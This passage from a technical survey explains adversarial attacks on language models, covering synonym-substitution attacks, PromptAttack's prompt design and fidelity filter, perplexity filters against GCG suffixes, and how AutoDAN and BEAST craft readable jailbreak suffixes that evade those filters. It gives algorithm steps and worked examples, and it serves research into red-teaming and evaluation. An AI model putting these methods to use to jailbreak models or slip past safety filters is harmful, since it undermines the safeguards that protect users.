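4. If any remaining replacement flips the label, stop and use the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise use the one that lowers confidence most, and go on to the next word.

On short film reviews, this cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six.

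A fixed list of synonyms ignores context, so Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used BERT to propose the replacements. Their attack cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy to 10.6%. BERT's suggestions fit the sentence but can change its meaning. If "cat" is missing from "I like the cat", "dog" fills the gap just as well. The attack therefore leaves the original word in place when BERT makes its suggestions, which brings them closer in meaning. For sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms using a dictionary, since BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms. The TextBugger paper describes a similar problem with one popular set of word embeddings, in which the nearest neighbour of "worst" was "better".

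### How often the meaning survived

Each of these attacks came with some evidence that it preserved the meaning of the text. For TextFooler, human judges gave the original and the rewrite the same label for 92% of film reviews. They also rated the pairs 0.91 for similarity, on a scale where 1 meant "similar" and 0 meant "dissimilar".

Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28, which is close to "not sure". One of them turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

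They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules, using human ratings to choose much higher similarity thresholds and adding a grammar checker. On short film reviews, the average human rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and the success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The new thresholds must have rejected some good rewrites too, so 10.6% probably understates how often attacks using true synonyms can succeed. Even so, most of the original success rate seems to have come from a loose definition of "synonym".

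Loose rules can also make one attack look better than another. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same rules, the older one won narrowly, by 95.0% to 91.1% with loose rules and by 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones. (It also used far more queries.)

Later studies mostly agree that the synonyms were poor. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), people generally disagreed that the new words preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four widely used substitution methods produced a large share of invalid replacements, partly because they ignored the different senses of a word. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) wrongly credits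 Morris and colleagues with finding that 38% of rewrites change the meaning; their 38% is the share that introduced grammatical errors.

### AdvGLUE: keeping only the rewrites that people accept

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, the test set in *Adversarial GLUE*, by running many attacks and having people check the results. It uses five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and in QQP, whether two questions are duplicates. In MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

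Machine-made rewrites had to fool all three of the models used to build the set (versions of BERT and RoBERTa) and stay close to the original. For word-level attacks, this meant changing no more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each rewrite that passed these automatic checks, and it stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose the original label.

About 90% of the rewrites failed either the automatic checks or the human review. On film reviews, TextFooler's success rate dropped from 95% to 9%. The automatic checks removed around 60–80% of all the rewrites, and many of those may have been good sentences that fooled only one model. The body of the paper therefore doesn't support the abstract's claim that the whole 90% failed because they changed the meaning or confused annotators. Among the rewrites that reached human annotators, 30–40% failed because the annotators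 didn't agree on a label, and another 20–30% failed because the majority chose a different label. People therefore rejected between half and 70% of the rewrites they saw. This still reflects badly on the attacks, particularly as the automatic checks had already removed the most heavily altered texts.

AdvGLUE was hard for the models of 2021. The average score of ELECTRA, one of the best, fell from 93.2 on ordinary GLUE to 41.7. But AdvGLUE's machine-made examples target BERT and RoBERTa, so running it on a newer model tests whether those examples transfer. GPT-3.5 might do well simply because nobody had searched for examples that fool GPT-3.5.

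### How PromptAttack works

Running a search like TextFooler's against GPT-3.5 would have been expensive, so Xu and colleagues had the model do the rewriting. The attack needs only text access and uses one prompt with three parts.

- The original input gives the sample and its correct label, for example a film review and the statement that it is positive.
- The attack objective asks for a new version that keeps the meaning but that the model would classify differently.
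- The attack guidance names one kind of edit and asks for the new sentence alone, with no commentary.

There are nine kinds of edit. The invented examples below apply each one to the review "The plot is thin, but the cast is a delight".

| Edit | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Put typos in up to two words | The plto is thin, but the cast is a delight |
| C2 | Change up to two letters | The plot is thim, but the cast is a delight |
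| C3 | Add up to two characters at the end | The plot is thin, but the cast is a delight :) |
| W1 | Replace up to two words with synonyms | The plot is thin, but the cast is a joy |
| W2 | Delete up to two words that add nothing | Plot is thin, but the cast is a delight |
| W3 | Add up to two neutral words | The plot is thin, but the whole cast is a delight |
| S1 | Add a meaningless social media handle | The plot is thin, but the cast is a delight @qmv7t |
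| S2 | Paraphrase | There isn't much story, but the actors are wonderful |
| S3 | Change the sentence structure | The cast is a delight, though the plot is thin |

TextBugger inspired PromptAttack's typos, and TextFooler and BERT-Attack inspired its synonyms. The big difference is that PromptAttack gets no feedback. TextFooler measures the effect of each swap and builds on the best one, while PromptAttack requests each edit once and uses the result.

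Two additions make the attack stronger. The few-shot version puts five examples of the edit into the prompt, each showing a sentence and its altered form. The ensemble version tries all nine edits on every sample and, if several make the model answer wrongly, keeps the one closest to the original.

### The fidelity filter and the success rate

A model may ignore the instruction to keep the meaning, so Xu and colleagues pass each rewrite through a fidelity filter with two tests. Let x be the original text and x̃ the rewrite. Let w(x, x̃) be the share of words changed, and B(x, x̃) the BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. The filter's output g is

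g(x, x̃) = x̃ if w(x, x̃) ≤ τ₁ and B(x, x̃) ≥ τ₂

g(x, x̃) = x otherwise

If a rewrite fails either test, PromptAttack uses the original text instead. For character and word edits, τ₁ is 15%, as in AdvGLUE. For sentence edits it is 100%, effectively no limit, because a good paraphrase may change nearly every word. The threshold τ₂ is the average BERTScore of the AdvGLUE examples for the same task, which ranges from 0.924 to 0.938 and is 0.933 for film reviews.

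*BERTScore* (2019) was designed to compare machine-written text with a reference text. A language model (here RoBERTa) gives every word an embedding that depends on the words around it. For each word in the original, the program finds the most similar word in the rewrite, and it averages these similarities to get P. It does the same from the rewrite to the original to get Q. The score combines the two:

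B = 2PQ / (P + Q)

The attack success rate counts only samples that the model labelled correctly before the attack. If y is the correct label of the original and f is the model's answer,

ASR = (number of samples with f(x) = y and f(g(x, x̃)) ≠ y) / (number of samples with f(x) = y)

The film review above has ten words and the label "positive". Suppose the model gets it right, and that three rewrites then turn out as follows. (The BERTScores and the model's answers are invented.)

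| Rewrite | Words changed | BERTScore | Text the model labels | Model's label | Counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delight" becomes "joy" | 10% | 0.98 | Rewrite | Negative | Yes |
| "thin" becomes "slight", "delight" becomes "joy" | 20% | 0.96 | Original | Positive | No |
| "delight" becomes "disaster" | 10% | 0.94 | Rewrite | Negative | Yes |

The first rewrite exposes a real mistake by the model. The second fails the filter because it changes two words out of ten, which is more than 15%. The instructions allow two changed words, but the filter accepts them only in a sentence of at least 14 words. The third counts as a success even though the model is right, because the formula compares the model's answer with the label of the original review.

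Such cases count towards the attack success rate (ASR). If the model labels four of five reviews correctly, the fifth is excluded. If a rewrite like "joy" then changes the model's label for one of the four, a rewrite like "disaster" changes it for another, and the other two labels stay the same, the reported ASR is 2/4, or 50%. Only one of those changes is a real error, a rate of 25%.

### Results

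The table shows the average success rate over the GLUE tasks, counting MNLI's two versions separately.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 25.51% | 37.58% | 40.76% |
| PromptAttack, ensemble | 42.54% | 50.82% | 63.20% |
| PromptAttack, ensemble and few-shot | 48.34% | 40.08% | 61.80% |

On GPT-3.5, the full attack raised the average success rate across the six tasks from 25.51% to 48.34%, a gain of about 23 points. The often quoted gain of 42 points is for SST-2, the film review task, where the rate rose from 33.04% to 75.23%. On the other five tasks, it rose from 24% to 43% on average.

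The large gain on film reviews deserves some suspicion. Worked examples raised the success rate there from 10% to 39% for paraphrasing and from 18% to 49% for changing the sentence structure. On the other tasks, the same edits with worked examples succeeded only 6–13% of the time. Both are sentence edits, which have no limit on changed words, and the tone of a review is easy to shift by accident. In one published success, the original review calls the film *Chelsea Walls* an endurance challenge with virtually nothing interesting in it, while the rewrite calls it an "exhilarating" one. GPT-3.5 labelled the rewrite positive, and some people would too. Xu and colleagues relied on the automatic filter rather than human annotators, so nobody knows how many successes are like this.

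No single edit averaged more than a 17% success rate on GPT-3.5, so the headline figure depends on having nine tries. GCG's best-known transfer figures also depend on several tries. Synonym swaps, the main tool of the older attacks, succeeded least often, at 3% without worked examples. This makes sense if TextFooler succeeded by testing many candidate words and using loose rules about what counted as a synonym, because PromptAttack does not test its swaps one by one.

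The filter cut the few-shot ensemble's success rate against Llama 2 7B on film reviews from 99.86% to 48.39%. The smaller model tended to copy the format of the worked examples, so it returned the old sentence, an arrow and a new sentence. One such output began by saying that the humour "falls flat" and ended by saying that it "resonates deeply". Xu and colleagues rightly call success rates without the filter meaningless.

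Results also varied widely with the description of the classification task. On QNLI, the same ensemble attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 5% of the time with a plain task description and 88% of the time when the description included a few solved examples. A developer who changes a model's instructions may therefore change its measured robustness more than an attacker could by switching methods.

The transfer results in *An LLM can Fool Itself* suggest that the attack doesn't depend on a model having special insight into its own mistakes, although the title implies that it does. Rewrites from GPT-3.5 fooled Llama 2 7B 65% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama 2 7B's own rewrites. GPT-3.5 was probably just better at following instructions to edit a sentence.

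### Calls per sample

Xu and colleagues describe the attack as needing only a few queries. They give no number, but the ensemble method implies one. For each sample, the model must

- label the original text (1 call),
- write one rewrite for each kind of edit (9 calls),
- label each rewrite that passes the filter (up to 9 calls).

This takes at most 19 calls to the target model. The filter adds none because it runs on a separate, smaller model. If the target model gets the original wrong, the sample drops out after one call. An attacker could make slightly fewer calls by labelling the rewrites in order of BERTScore and stopping at the first success. The few-shot version takes the same number of calls but uses longer prompts.

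For comparison, *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) gives the average number of queries that word-substitution attacks used on the same film review task. TextFooler needed 146, BERT-Attack 246, BeamAttack itself (which is unrelated to BEAST) 584, and a particle swarm search 3,523. GCG's standard run evaluates 256,000 candidates.

PromptAttack makes far fewer calls than these older attacks, but the counts are not directly comparable. The older attacks queried small classifiers that returned a score, while about half of PromptAttack's calls make a large language model write a whole sentence. However, PromptAttack works on a service that returns only text, where TextFooler could not run as published.

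### What the filter misses

Both halves of the filter measure how much of the text has changed. Neither directly tests whether the new text makes the same claim.

The word count is the cruder of the two measures because it ignores meaning. In a ten-word sentence, replacing "delight" with "joy" counts the same as replacing it with "disaster". Adding "not" to a sentence of ordinary length changes very few words but can reverse the verdict.

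BERTScore should do better, since "joy" is closer to "delight" than "disaster" is, but averaging over all the words weakens it. Suppose an attacker changes one word in a sentence of n words, and that the embeddings of the other words stay the same. Then P and Q both equal (n − 1 + s)/n, where s is the similarity between the old word and the new one. The rewrite passes when

s ≥ 1 − n(1 − τ₂)

With the film review threshold and ten words, s only needs to be about 0.33. With 15 words or more, the right-hand side is below zero, so almost any replacement would pass. Real scores are lower than this calculation gives, because each embedding depends on the whole sentence and changing one word shifts the rest a little. But a crucial word still counts for less in a longer text.

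Tests on real sentences confirm that BERTScore is poor at detecting opposite meanings. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier experiments in which BERTScore stayed relatively high for negated sentences, though it fell for other kinds of damage. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives an example of a translation that swapped "happiness" for "anger" and still scored 0.85. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports an average of 0.85 for translations with a single error that reversed the sentiment.

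PromptAttack's threshold of 0.933 would have rejected a score of 0.85, so these examples don't prove that reversed reviews got through. But they do show that the filter has to separate good rewrites from bad ones within a narrow range near the top of the scale. Xu and colleagues print a headline about the rock band Phish's final concert in Vermont, which an older attack had turned into near-gibberish about a "crnceot in green". The altered headline still had a BERTScore of 0.80, only 0.05 less than a reversed sentence can score.

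Changes of emphasis are even harder to catch. "The cast is a delight, but the plot is thin" has the same words as the original review in a different order. A reader might well take the original as a recommendation and the reordered version as a warning. BERTScore can match every word with an identical one, and sentence edits have no word limit, so neither test is likely to reject the change.

Even edits that look harmless can carry meaning. Xu and colleagues highlight that adding ":)" to the end of a negative review could make GPT-3.5 call it positive. But a smiley conventionally signals a positive feeling. At the end of a sarcastic review it might mark the joke or soften the complaint, so it was somewhat reasonable for the model to treat it as a hint about sentiment. The random handle is a cleaner test because it has nothing to do with the film. It succeeded on 22% of film reviews without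 worked examples, which is good evidence of a real weakness in GPT-3.5.

### Better checks

The most direct remedy is to have people label the rewritten text without seeing the original label, as AdvGLUE did. Their labels show whether the model made a mistake, even when the meaning has shifted slightly. For example, one of PromptAttack's one-letter edits appears to turn "really bad movies" into "really sad movies". The review is still negative, so the answer "positive" is still wrong. This example would be kept under human labelling, even though it would fail a strict test of equivalence.

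However, human checks are slow, and people disagree. On AdvGLUE's film reviews, agreement between annotators was only 0.26 before filtering and 0.52 after, still only moderate on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some sentences have no clear right label, so it isn't fair to count a model's answers on them as wrong.

Another approach is to test for mutual entailment, where each text must follow from the other. "The cast is a disaster" fails this test. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* uses it for clinical questions, and its stated reason is that similarity scores are not enough. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether questions meet similar rules. Each question must entail the other, the new one may not add irrelevant information or omit anything important,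 and both must have the same correct answer. The "exhilarating" rewrite of the *Chelsea Walls* review would fail a test like this. The random handle would also fail, strictly speaking, because it is irrelevant information, so an evaluator who wants to test for distraction has to relax the rule against adding it.

A narrower check tests only whether the core assertion has changed. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026), which tests fact-checkers, uses GPT-4o for this check and adds two similarity thresholds, partly because a language model may be too lenient with text that a related model wrote. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) also uses a language model as judge, and identifies negation as the main weakness of embedding-based scores. These judges should catch reversals that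 BERTScore misses, but it is less clear that they catch shifts of emphasis, on which people themselves disagree.

The basic definition of an adversarial rewrite has not changed with the newer models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks language models that classify text without task-specific training, still counts a rewrite as adversarial only if it keeps the original meaning and causes the model to give the wrong label. But researchers now check more seriously whether the meaning is kept. PromptAttack's figures come from 2023 models and a 2023 filter, and repeating the experiment with current models and a judge that checks entailment could give much lower figures, or at least more credible ones.

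### Jailbreaks: the response has to match the request

A jailbreak prompt needs no such filter. It can contain anything, even gibberish, unless a defence screens for high-perplexity text.

The requirement to keep the meaning moves from the input to the response, which must answer the original request. Compliant answers about unrelated topics, like those of the two Qwen models, correspond to the "disaster" review. In both cases the output changed as the attacker wanted, and a simple rule would have recorded a success although the model had done nothing wrong.

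Some research also applies the classifier's requirement to safety, by changing the form of a request and keeping its content. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, found that models often kept much of their ability at ordinary tasks after such a change, while their rate of harmful replies rose far more sharply than that ability fell. Tests of this kind need to check that the altered request still asks for the same thing and that the reply provides it.

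## Late 2023 to 2024: perplexity filters and BEAST

GCG's suffixes look like nothing a person would type, so a simple defence is to measure how improbable each incoming message is and block the most improbable ones. Jain and colleagues tried this in September 2023. Their filter stopped almost every GCG suffix, but it also blocked many ordinary messages. Other researchers soon developed attacks whose suffixes read more like normal text, including BEAST in February 2024.

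### The perplexity filter

GCG in effect lowers the perplexity of the target reply. Its loss does not include the perplexity of the prompt, which is what the filter measures, so the search can produce gibberish prompts.

For a prompt of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the filter computes the average loss per token and blocks the prompt if

−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / n > T

Jain and colleagues set the threshold T at the highest value they found among AdvBench's harmful instructions without any suffix. The filter is meant only to catch the suffix, so it lets all of those instructions through and the model has to refuse them itself.

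Averaging the loss over the whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 3, followed by 20 suffix tokens with an average loss of 10. The overall average is 4.4, a perplexity of about 81, so the prompt might well pass, although the suffix alone has a perplexity of about 22,000. Jain and colleagues therefore built a second version that cuts the prompt into windows of ten tokens and blocks it if any window is too improbable.

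Across five open models, the plain filter let through at most 1% of the prompts attacked with ordinary GCG, and the windowed filter let through none. The suffixes came from a run on Vicuna and Guanaco. Without a filter, they succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% of requests to Guanaco.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add the prompt's own perplexity to the loss. Jain and colleagues tried this with a weight α:

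total loss = (1 − α) × target loss + α × prompt loss

At α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher weights, the attack did worse than the harmful request on its own. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate before filtering from 32% to 52%, and 32% of the shorter suffixes passed the windowed filter.

Jain and colleagues concluded that the optimisers of the time were too weak to break a model and pass a perplexity filter at once, and warned that this could change quickly, as it did. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used the harmless goal of making a model write the word "purple". A perplexity filter separated the original suffixes from natural prompts perfectly, but suffixes optimised to evade the filter had lower perplexity than the natural prompts. Boreiko,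 Panfilov and colleagues say in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) that the weak attacks of 2023 had created a false sense of security.

### What the filter costs ordinary users

Jain and colleagues also ran their filters on everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well models follow requests. On average, the plain filter blocked 6.3% of them and the windowed filter blocked 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% on ChatGLM to about 16% on Guanaco. They called the filter "heavy-handed" and said dropping one in ten ordinary queries would be untenable.

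How they set the threshold probably explains part of this. AdvBench's instructions are short, grammatical English sentences, so even the most improbable of them has fairly low perplexity. Real users paste in much more varied text. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas, who also proposed perplexity filtering in 2023, likewise found that perplexity alone could produce many false positives.

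The false-positive rate matters because attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 contained an adversarial suffix, a filter that caught every suffix but also blocked 8.9% of other messages would block about 890 legitimate messages for each attack.

A looser threshold flags fewer harmless prompts but also catches fewer attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind that allowed a perplexity filter to flag only 1% of harmless emails. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the filter caught 75% of the prompts from a search attack that appends random tokens, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro it caught 69%. It caught none of the prompts from two other attacks, which use a language model to write ordinary sentences.

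False alarms are also more common in some languages than in others. Boreiko and colleagues built a filter from counts of adjacent token pairs in a trillion tokens of mostly English text, and set it to accept 99.9% of natural text. When they translated 300 test requests into other languages, it rejected 69% of the Finnish ones, 38% of the French and 29% of the German, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. It rejected almost none in Japanese, Korean or Chinese. These figures apply to one unusual filter, but a developer who tested it only on English prompts would have missed the problem.

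Jain and colleagues suggest passing a flagged message to a second defence instead of discarding it. For example, another model could paraphrase the message, which keeps the request but rarely reproduces the exact tokens of the suffix. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no suffix. Paraphrasing every message lowered the quality of the answers by around 10%, so paraphrasing only the flagged ones makes sense.

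### Readable suffixes

*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was designed to get past perplexity filters by using probable text. Its gradient-based search builds the suffix from left to right, favouring tokens that both suit the attack and read naturally. To test it, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues built their own filter. They measured more than 20,000 real user messages, which had a median perplexity of 126, and set the threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of them.

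The table shows results for one suffix tried on new requests to Vicuna-7B.

| Method | Perplexity of suffix | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity term | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

AutoDAN's suffixes were more predictable than most of what people write, so a stricter perplexity threshold would not have helped much. To push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to block over 90% of normal messages.

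"Readable" here means only that a language model assigns the text a high probability. It does not mean that the text preserves the meaning of an original, which PromptAttack requires. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example, using perplexities from the older model GPT-2.

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
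| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

A perplexity filter with a threshold of 500 would block the typo, even though it preserves the meaning, and accept the sentence that reverses the meaning. Such a filter therefore cannot replace a check on meaning, and a low perplexity score is not evidence that an attack on a classifier has exposed a real mistake.

A readable suffix causes a different problem for jailbreaks. The model can treat it as part of the request, which may change what the user is asking for.

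### How BEAST works

BEAST produces readable text more simply than AutoDAN does. It builds the suffix one token at a time, sampling candidates from the target model and keeping those that make the attacker's desired reply more likely. Its three settings are the number of candidates to keep (k₁), the number of ways to extend each one (k₂), and the length of the suffix (L).

1. Give the model the user's request as if it were an unfinished message, and take the model's probabilities for the next token. Draw k₁ different tokens at random, with likelier tokens having a better chance. These are the first candidates.
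2. For each candidate, run the model again and draw k₂ different next tokens in the same way. This gives k₁ × k₂ longer candidates.
3. Put each one into the full chat template and compute its loss, the perplexity of the target reply.
4. Keep the k₁ candidates with the lowest loss. Also keep a record of the best candidate from any round so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the suffix has L tokens, then return the best candidate on record.

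For a target of H tokens, this perplexity is exp(L(x) / H), where L(x) is the loss that GCG minimises.

The candidates kept at each round are the "beam" in beam search, which HotFlip had also used. BEAST uses no gradients, so it only needs to run the model forwards. It also keeps a record of the best candidate so far, which avoids a small weakness of the published GCG algorithm, which can end on a worse suffix than one it found earlier. However, unlike GCG, which can replace any token at any step, BEAST never changes a token once it has added it to a candidate. It can recover from a bad start only if other candidates in the beam started better.

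### Two rounds by hand

Take "Suggest a fruit" again, with the three-token target "Try a quince", and let k₁ and k₂ both be 2. The probabilities in this example are invented. With no suffix, the target has a probability of 0.001 and a perplexity of 10. Suppose the first two tokens drawn are "for" and "that". BEAST extends each in two ways before scoring anything. It then scores the four results, keeps the best two, and repeats these steps with them.

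| Round | Suffix | Probability of target | Perplexity of target | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for jelly | 0.008 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 1 | for breakfast | 0.0005 | 12.6 | No |
| 1 | that needs | 0.002 | 7.9 | Yes |
| 1 | that is | 0.001 | 10.0 | No |
| 2 | for jelly making | 0.010 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 2 | for jelly or | 0.006 | 5.5 | No |
| 2 | that needs cooking | 0.064 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 2 | that needs peeling | 0.003 | 6.9 | No |

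After the first round, "for jelly" is clearly ahead. In the second, "that needs cooking" overtakes it, because quinces are one of the few fruits that people nearly always cook. A search that kept only the leading phrase after the first round would have discarded "that needs" and never found "that needs cooking".

Every suffix in the table reads naturally because each token comes from the model's plausible continuations, and the loss is used only to choose among them. GCG instead draws candidates from the whole vocabulary at every position, and its loss does not favour tokens that fit the sentence.

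The example also shows how a readable suffix changes a request. "Suggest a fruit that needs cooking" is a different question from "Suggest a fruit", and "Try a quince" is a sensible answer to it. Something similar happened in one of the Llama-2 jailbreaks that Sadasivan and colleagues print. The original request was for political disinformation, but the suffix turned it into a request for an April Fools' joke. The model wrote a silly story about a candidate who had faked an alien invasion, which is hardly the harm the original request was meant to cause.

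### Speed, success and readability

Sadasivan and colleagues set k₁ and k₂ to the same value, k, so one parameter controls the trade-off. The first token needs no scoring, which leaves L − 1 rounds of k² candidates each. With k = 15 and L = 40 tokens, that is 39 × 225 = 8,775 candidates, compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run.

| k | Candidates for 40 tokens | Result on Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
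| 3 | 351 | 66% success in ten seconds |
| 7 | 1,911 | Best setting against a perplexity filter (70%) |
| 15 | 8,775 | 98% success in 2.65 minutes |

A larger k gives the search more tokens to choose from, which raises the success rate but makes the run longer and the text worse. The text gets worse because the k tokens drawn at each step must all be different. After "the Golden Gate", nearly all the probability is on "Bridge", so a draw of three tokens has to include two odd ones, and a draw of 15 has to include 14. If one of the odd tokens makes the target reply more likely, the search keeps it, and the next token has to follow a sentence that already makes little sense.

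At k = 15, many of the published BEAST suffixes are only partly readable, starting as normal English and ending in fragments and broken words. Sadasivan and colleagues list readability among BEAST's advantages over GCG, but on their rating form they told human raters to ignore "the gibberish suffix".

The BEAST paper's test with a perplexity filter is fairer. The filter blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest-perplexity AdvBench instruction, much as Jain and colleagues' filter had done. BEAST's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell to 70%, whether the search had one minute, two minutes or no time limit. The figure probably stays the same because a search with k = 7 finishes inside a minute. BEAST therefore loses about a quarter of its successes to this filter, while GCG would lose nearly all of its own.

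The success rate of Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN also fell in this test, from 70% to 48%, although the filter in its own paper had not lowered it. Saying that an attack passes a perplexity filter therefore means little without the threshold and the text to which it applies. Boreiko and colleagues' more lenient filter reduced BEAST's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 32% to 26%, and GCG's from 70% to zero.

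### Results on one graphics card

Sadasivan and colleagues ran BEAST on the first 100 AdvBench instructions using a single Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory.

| Model | No suffix | One minute per prompt | Two minutes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 96% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 87% |
| Guanaco-7B | 93% | 100% | 100% |
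| Falcon-7B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-7B | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 9% | 12% |

Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia answered nearly every prompt without an attack, so their scores of 100% are almost no evidence of BEAST's effectiveness. BEAST made the most difference on the two Vicuna models, which were easy to jailbreak by the standards of the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat was the hardest target in the set, and BEAST mostly failed against it, which Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

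The scoring rule was lenient. Each prompt was given to the model five times and counted as a success if at least one reply contained no stock refusal phrase, which is itself a flawed test. If a model complied with a prompt 20% of the time, at least one of five replies would comply 67% of the time. The rule is reasonable for modelling an attacker who can regenerate replies, but it gives a higher success rate than scoring one reply per prompt.

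Human raters also checked 50 prompts and replies from Vicuna-7B, with five raters for each. They judged that the model had given the requested information in 96% of cases, close to the 98% from the automatic rule. This is decent evidence for Vicuna-7B, though with 50 cases the true rate could be from about 86% to 99%. The check did not cover the other six models. It would have been most useful for Llama-2, because a handful of wrongly scored replies could account for much of its 9%.

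Boreiko and colleagues later found much lower success rates for BEAST. They ran it with k = 15, 40 tokens and no time limit on 300 requests from a different benchmark, HarmBench. They gave every model a safety-minded system prompt and used a trained judge model to score the replies. BEAST succeeded on 32% of requests to Vicuna-13B and 3% to Llama-2-7B, and averaged 10% over ten models. GCG, which BEAST was supposed to improve on, averaged 28%. The judge, system prompt and requests all differed from the original BEAST experiment, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the drop. A weaker search doesn't explain it, because BEAST had the same settings as in its original 98% result.

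### What BEAST was faster than

The abstract of the BEAST paper reports an 89% success rate in under a minute, compared with 70% in over an hour for a gradient-based baseline. That baseline is the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues, which took 66 minutes per prompt. Sadasivan and colleagues chose it to represent gradient-based attacks in general and did not time GCG. Their claim that BEAST is 25 to 65 times faster than such attacks fits the AutoDAN figure (66 minutes, against 2.65 minutes or one minute for BEAST) and is not a measured speed-up over GCG.

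The time limits also favour BEAST in a comparison with a different attack, also called AutoDAN, which uses GPT-4 to evolve handwritten jailbreak prompts. This attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B was only 24% within two minutes, a limit that cut it off shortly before it would usually have finished. With no limit, it reached 100% in an average of 2.87 minutes, slightly better than BEAST's 98% in 2.65 minutes, and the perplexity filter did not reduce its success rate. Its disadvantages are that it needs paid access to GPT-4 and existing handwritten prompts, while BEAST needs only the target model and a graphics card.

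Work by Shi and colleagues gives some independent support for the basic approach. They used a related beam search to try to make Gemini follow instructions hidden in an email. In early tests, the search was more efficient than GCG at finding prompts that worked across many conversations, so they dropped GCG from the study.

BEAST can also produce a universal suffix by adding up the losses for several requests. Sadasivan and colleagues made two suffixes for each Vicuna model, each from ten requests, and tried them on 80 others. The suffixes worked on 84% of the new requests to Vicuna-7B and 68% of those to Vicuna-13B. Reducing k from 15 to 10 cut the Vicuna-13B figure to 48%, so a wide beam seems to matter more when one suffix has to work on many requests.

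### BEAST is not a black-box attack in the usual sense

BEAST needs access to token probabilities, although people sometimes call it a black-box attack because it uses no gradients. It uses these probabilities to draw the next tokens and to score the target reply. Drawing the tokens is difficult for an outsider because it requires probabilities for how the model would continue the user's message, and chat services that report probabilities normally do so only for the assistant's reply. An attacker could draw the tokens from a different model, but would still need the target model's probabilities for the scoring.

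Shi and colleagues, like Hong and colleagues, class access to output probabilities as gray-box. They add that attackers can often approximate a model's loss indirectly, so hiding the probabilities makes an attack like BEAST harder but may not prevent it. The BEAST paper's results all come from open models running on the researchers' own hardware, where the probabilities were available, so they don't show that BEAST works on a commercial chatbot.

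### False answers and training data

The same search works with other losses. Sadasivan and colleagues used a reversed loss to make Vicuna answer more questions wrongly, and it had a similar effect on Llama-2-7B, raising the share of wrong answers from 41% to 53%. Raters also found 22% of Vicuna's answers irrelevant to the original question, compared with 2% of Llama-2's. Some wrong answers were plain errors. After a garbled suffix, for example, Vicuna said that eating a few watermelon seeds could be fatal. Others seem to answer a different question. When a prompt asked how people can contact the dead and the suffix added a query about religious practices, Llama-2 reasonably listed some practices. The third use is membership inference, working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. BEAST adds a suffix that makes the whole text more probable, on the theory that this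 is easier for texts the model has seen. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it raised the average score of one existing test from 58.6 to 59.9 and of another from 56.4 to 59.1. The gains were small and inconsistent, and the second test's score on Llama-2-7B fell from 69.7 to 58.3.

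## 2024 to 2026: stricter scoring and attacks adapted to the defence

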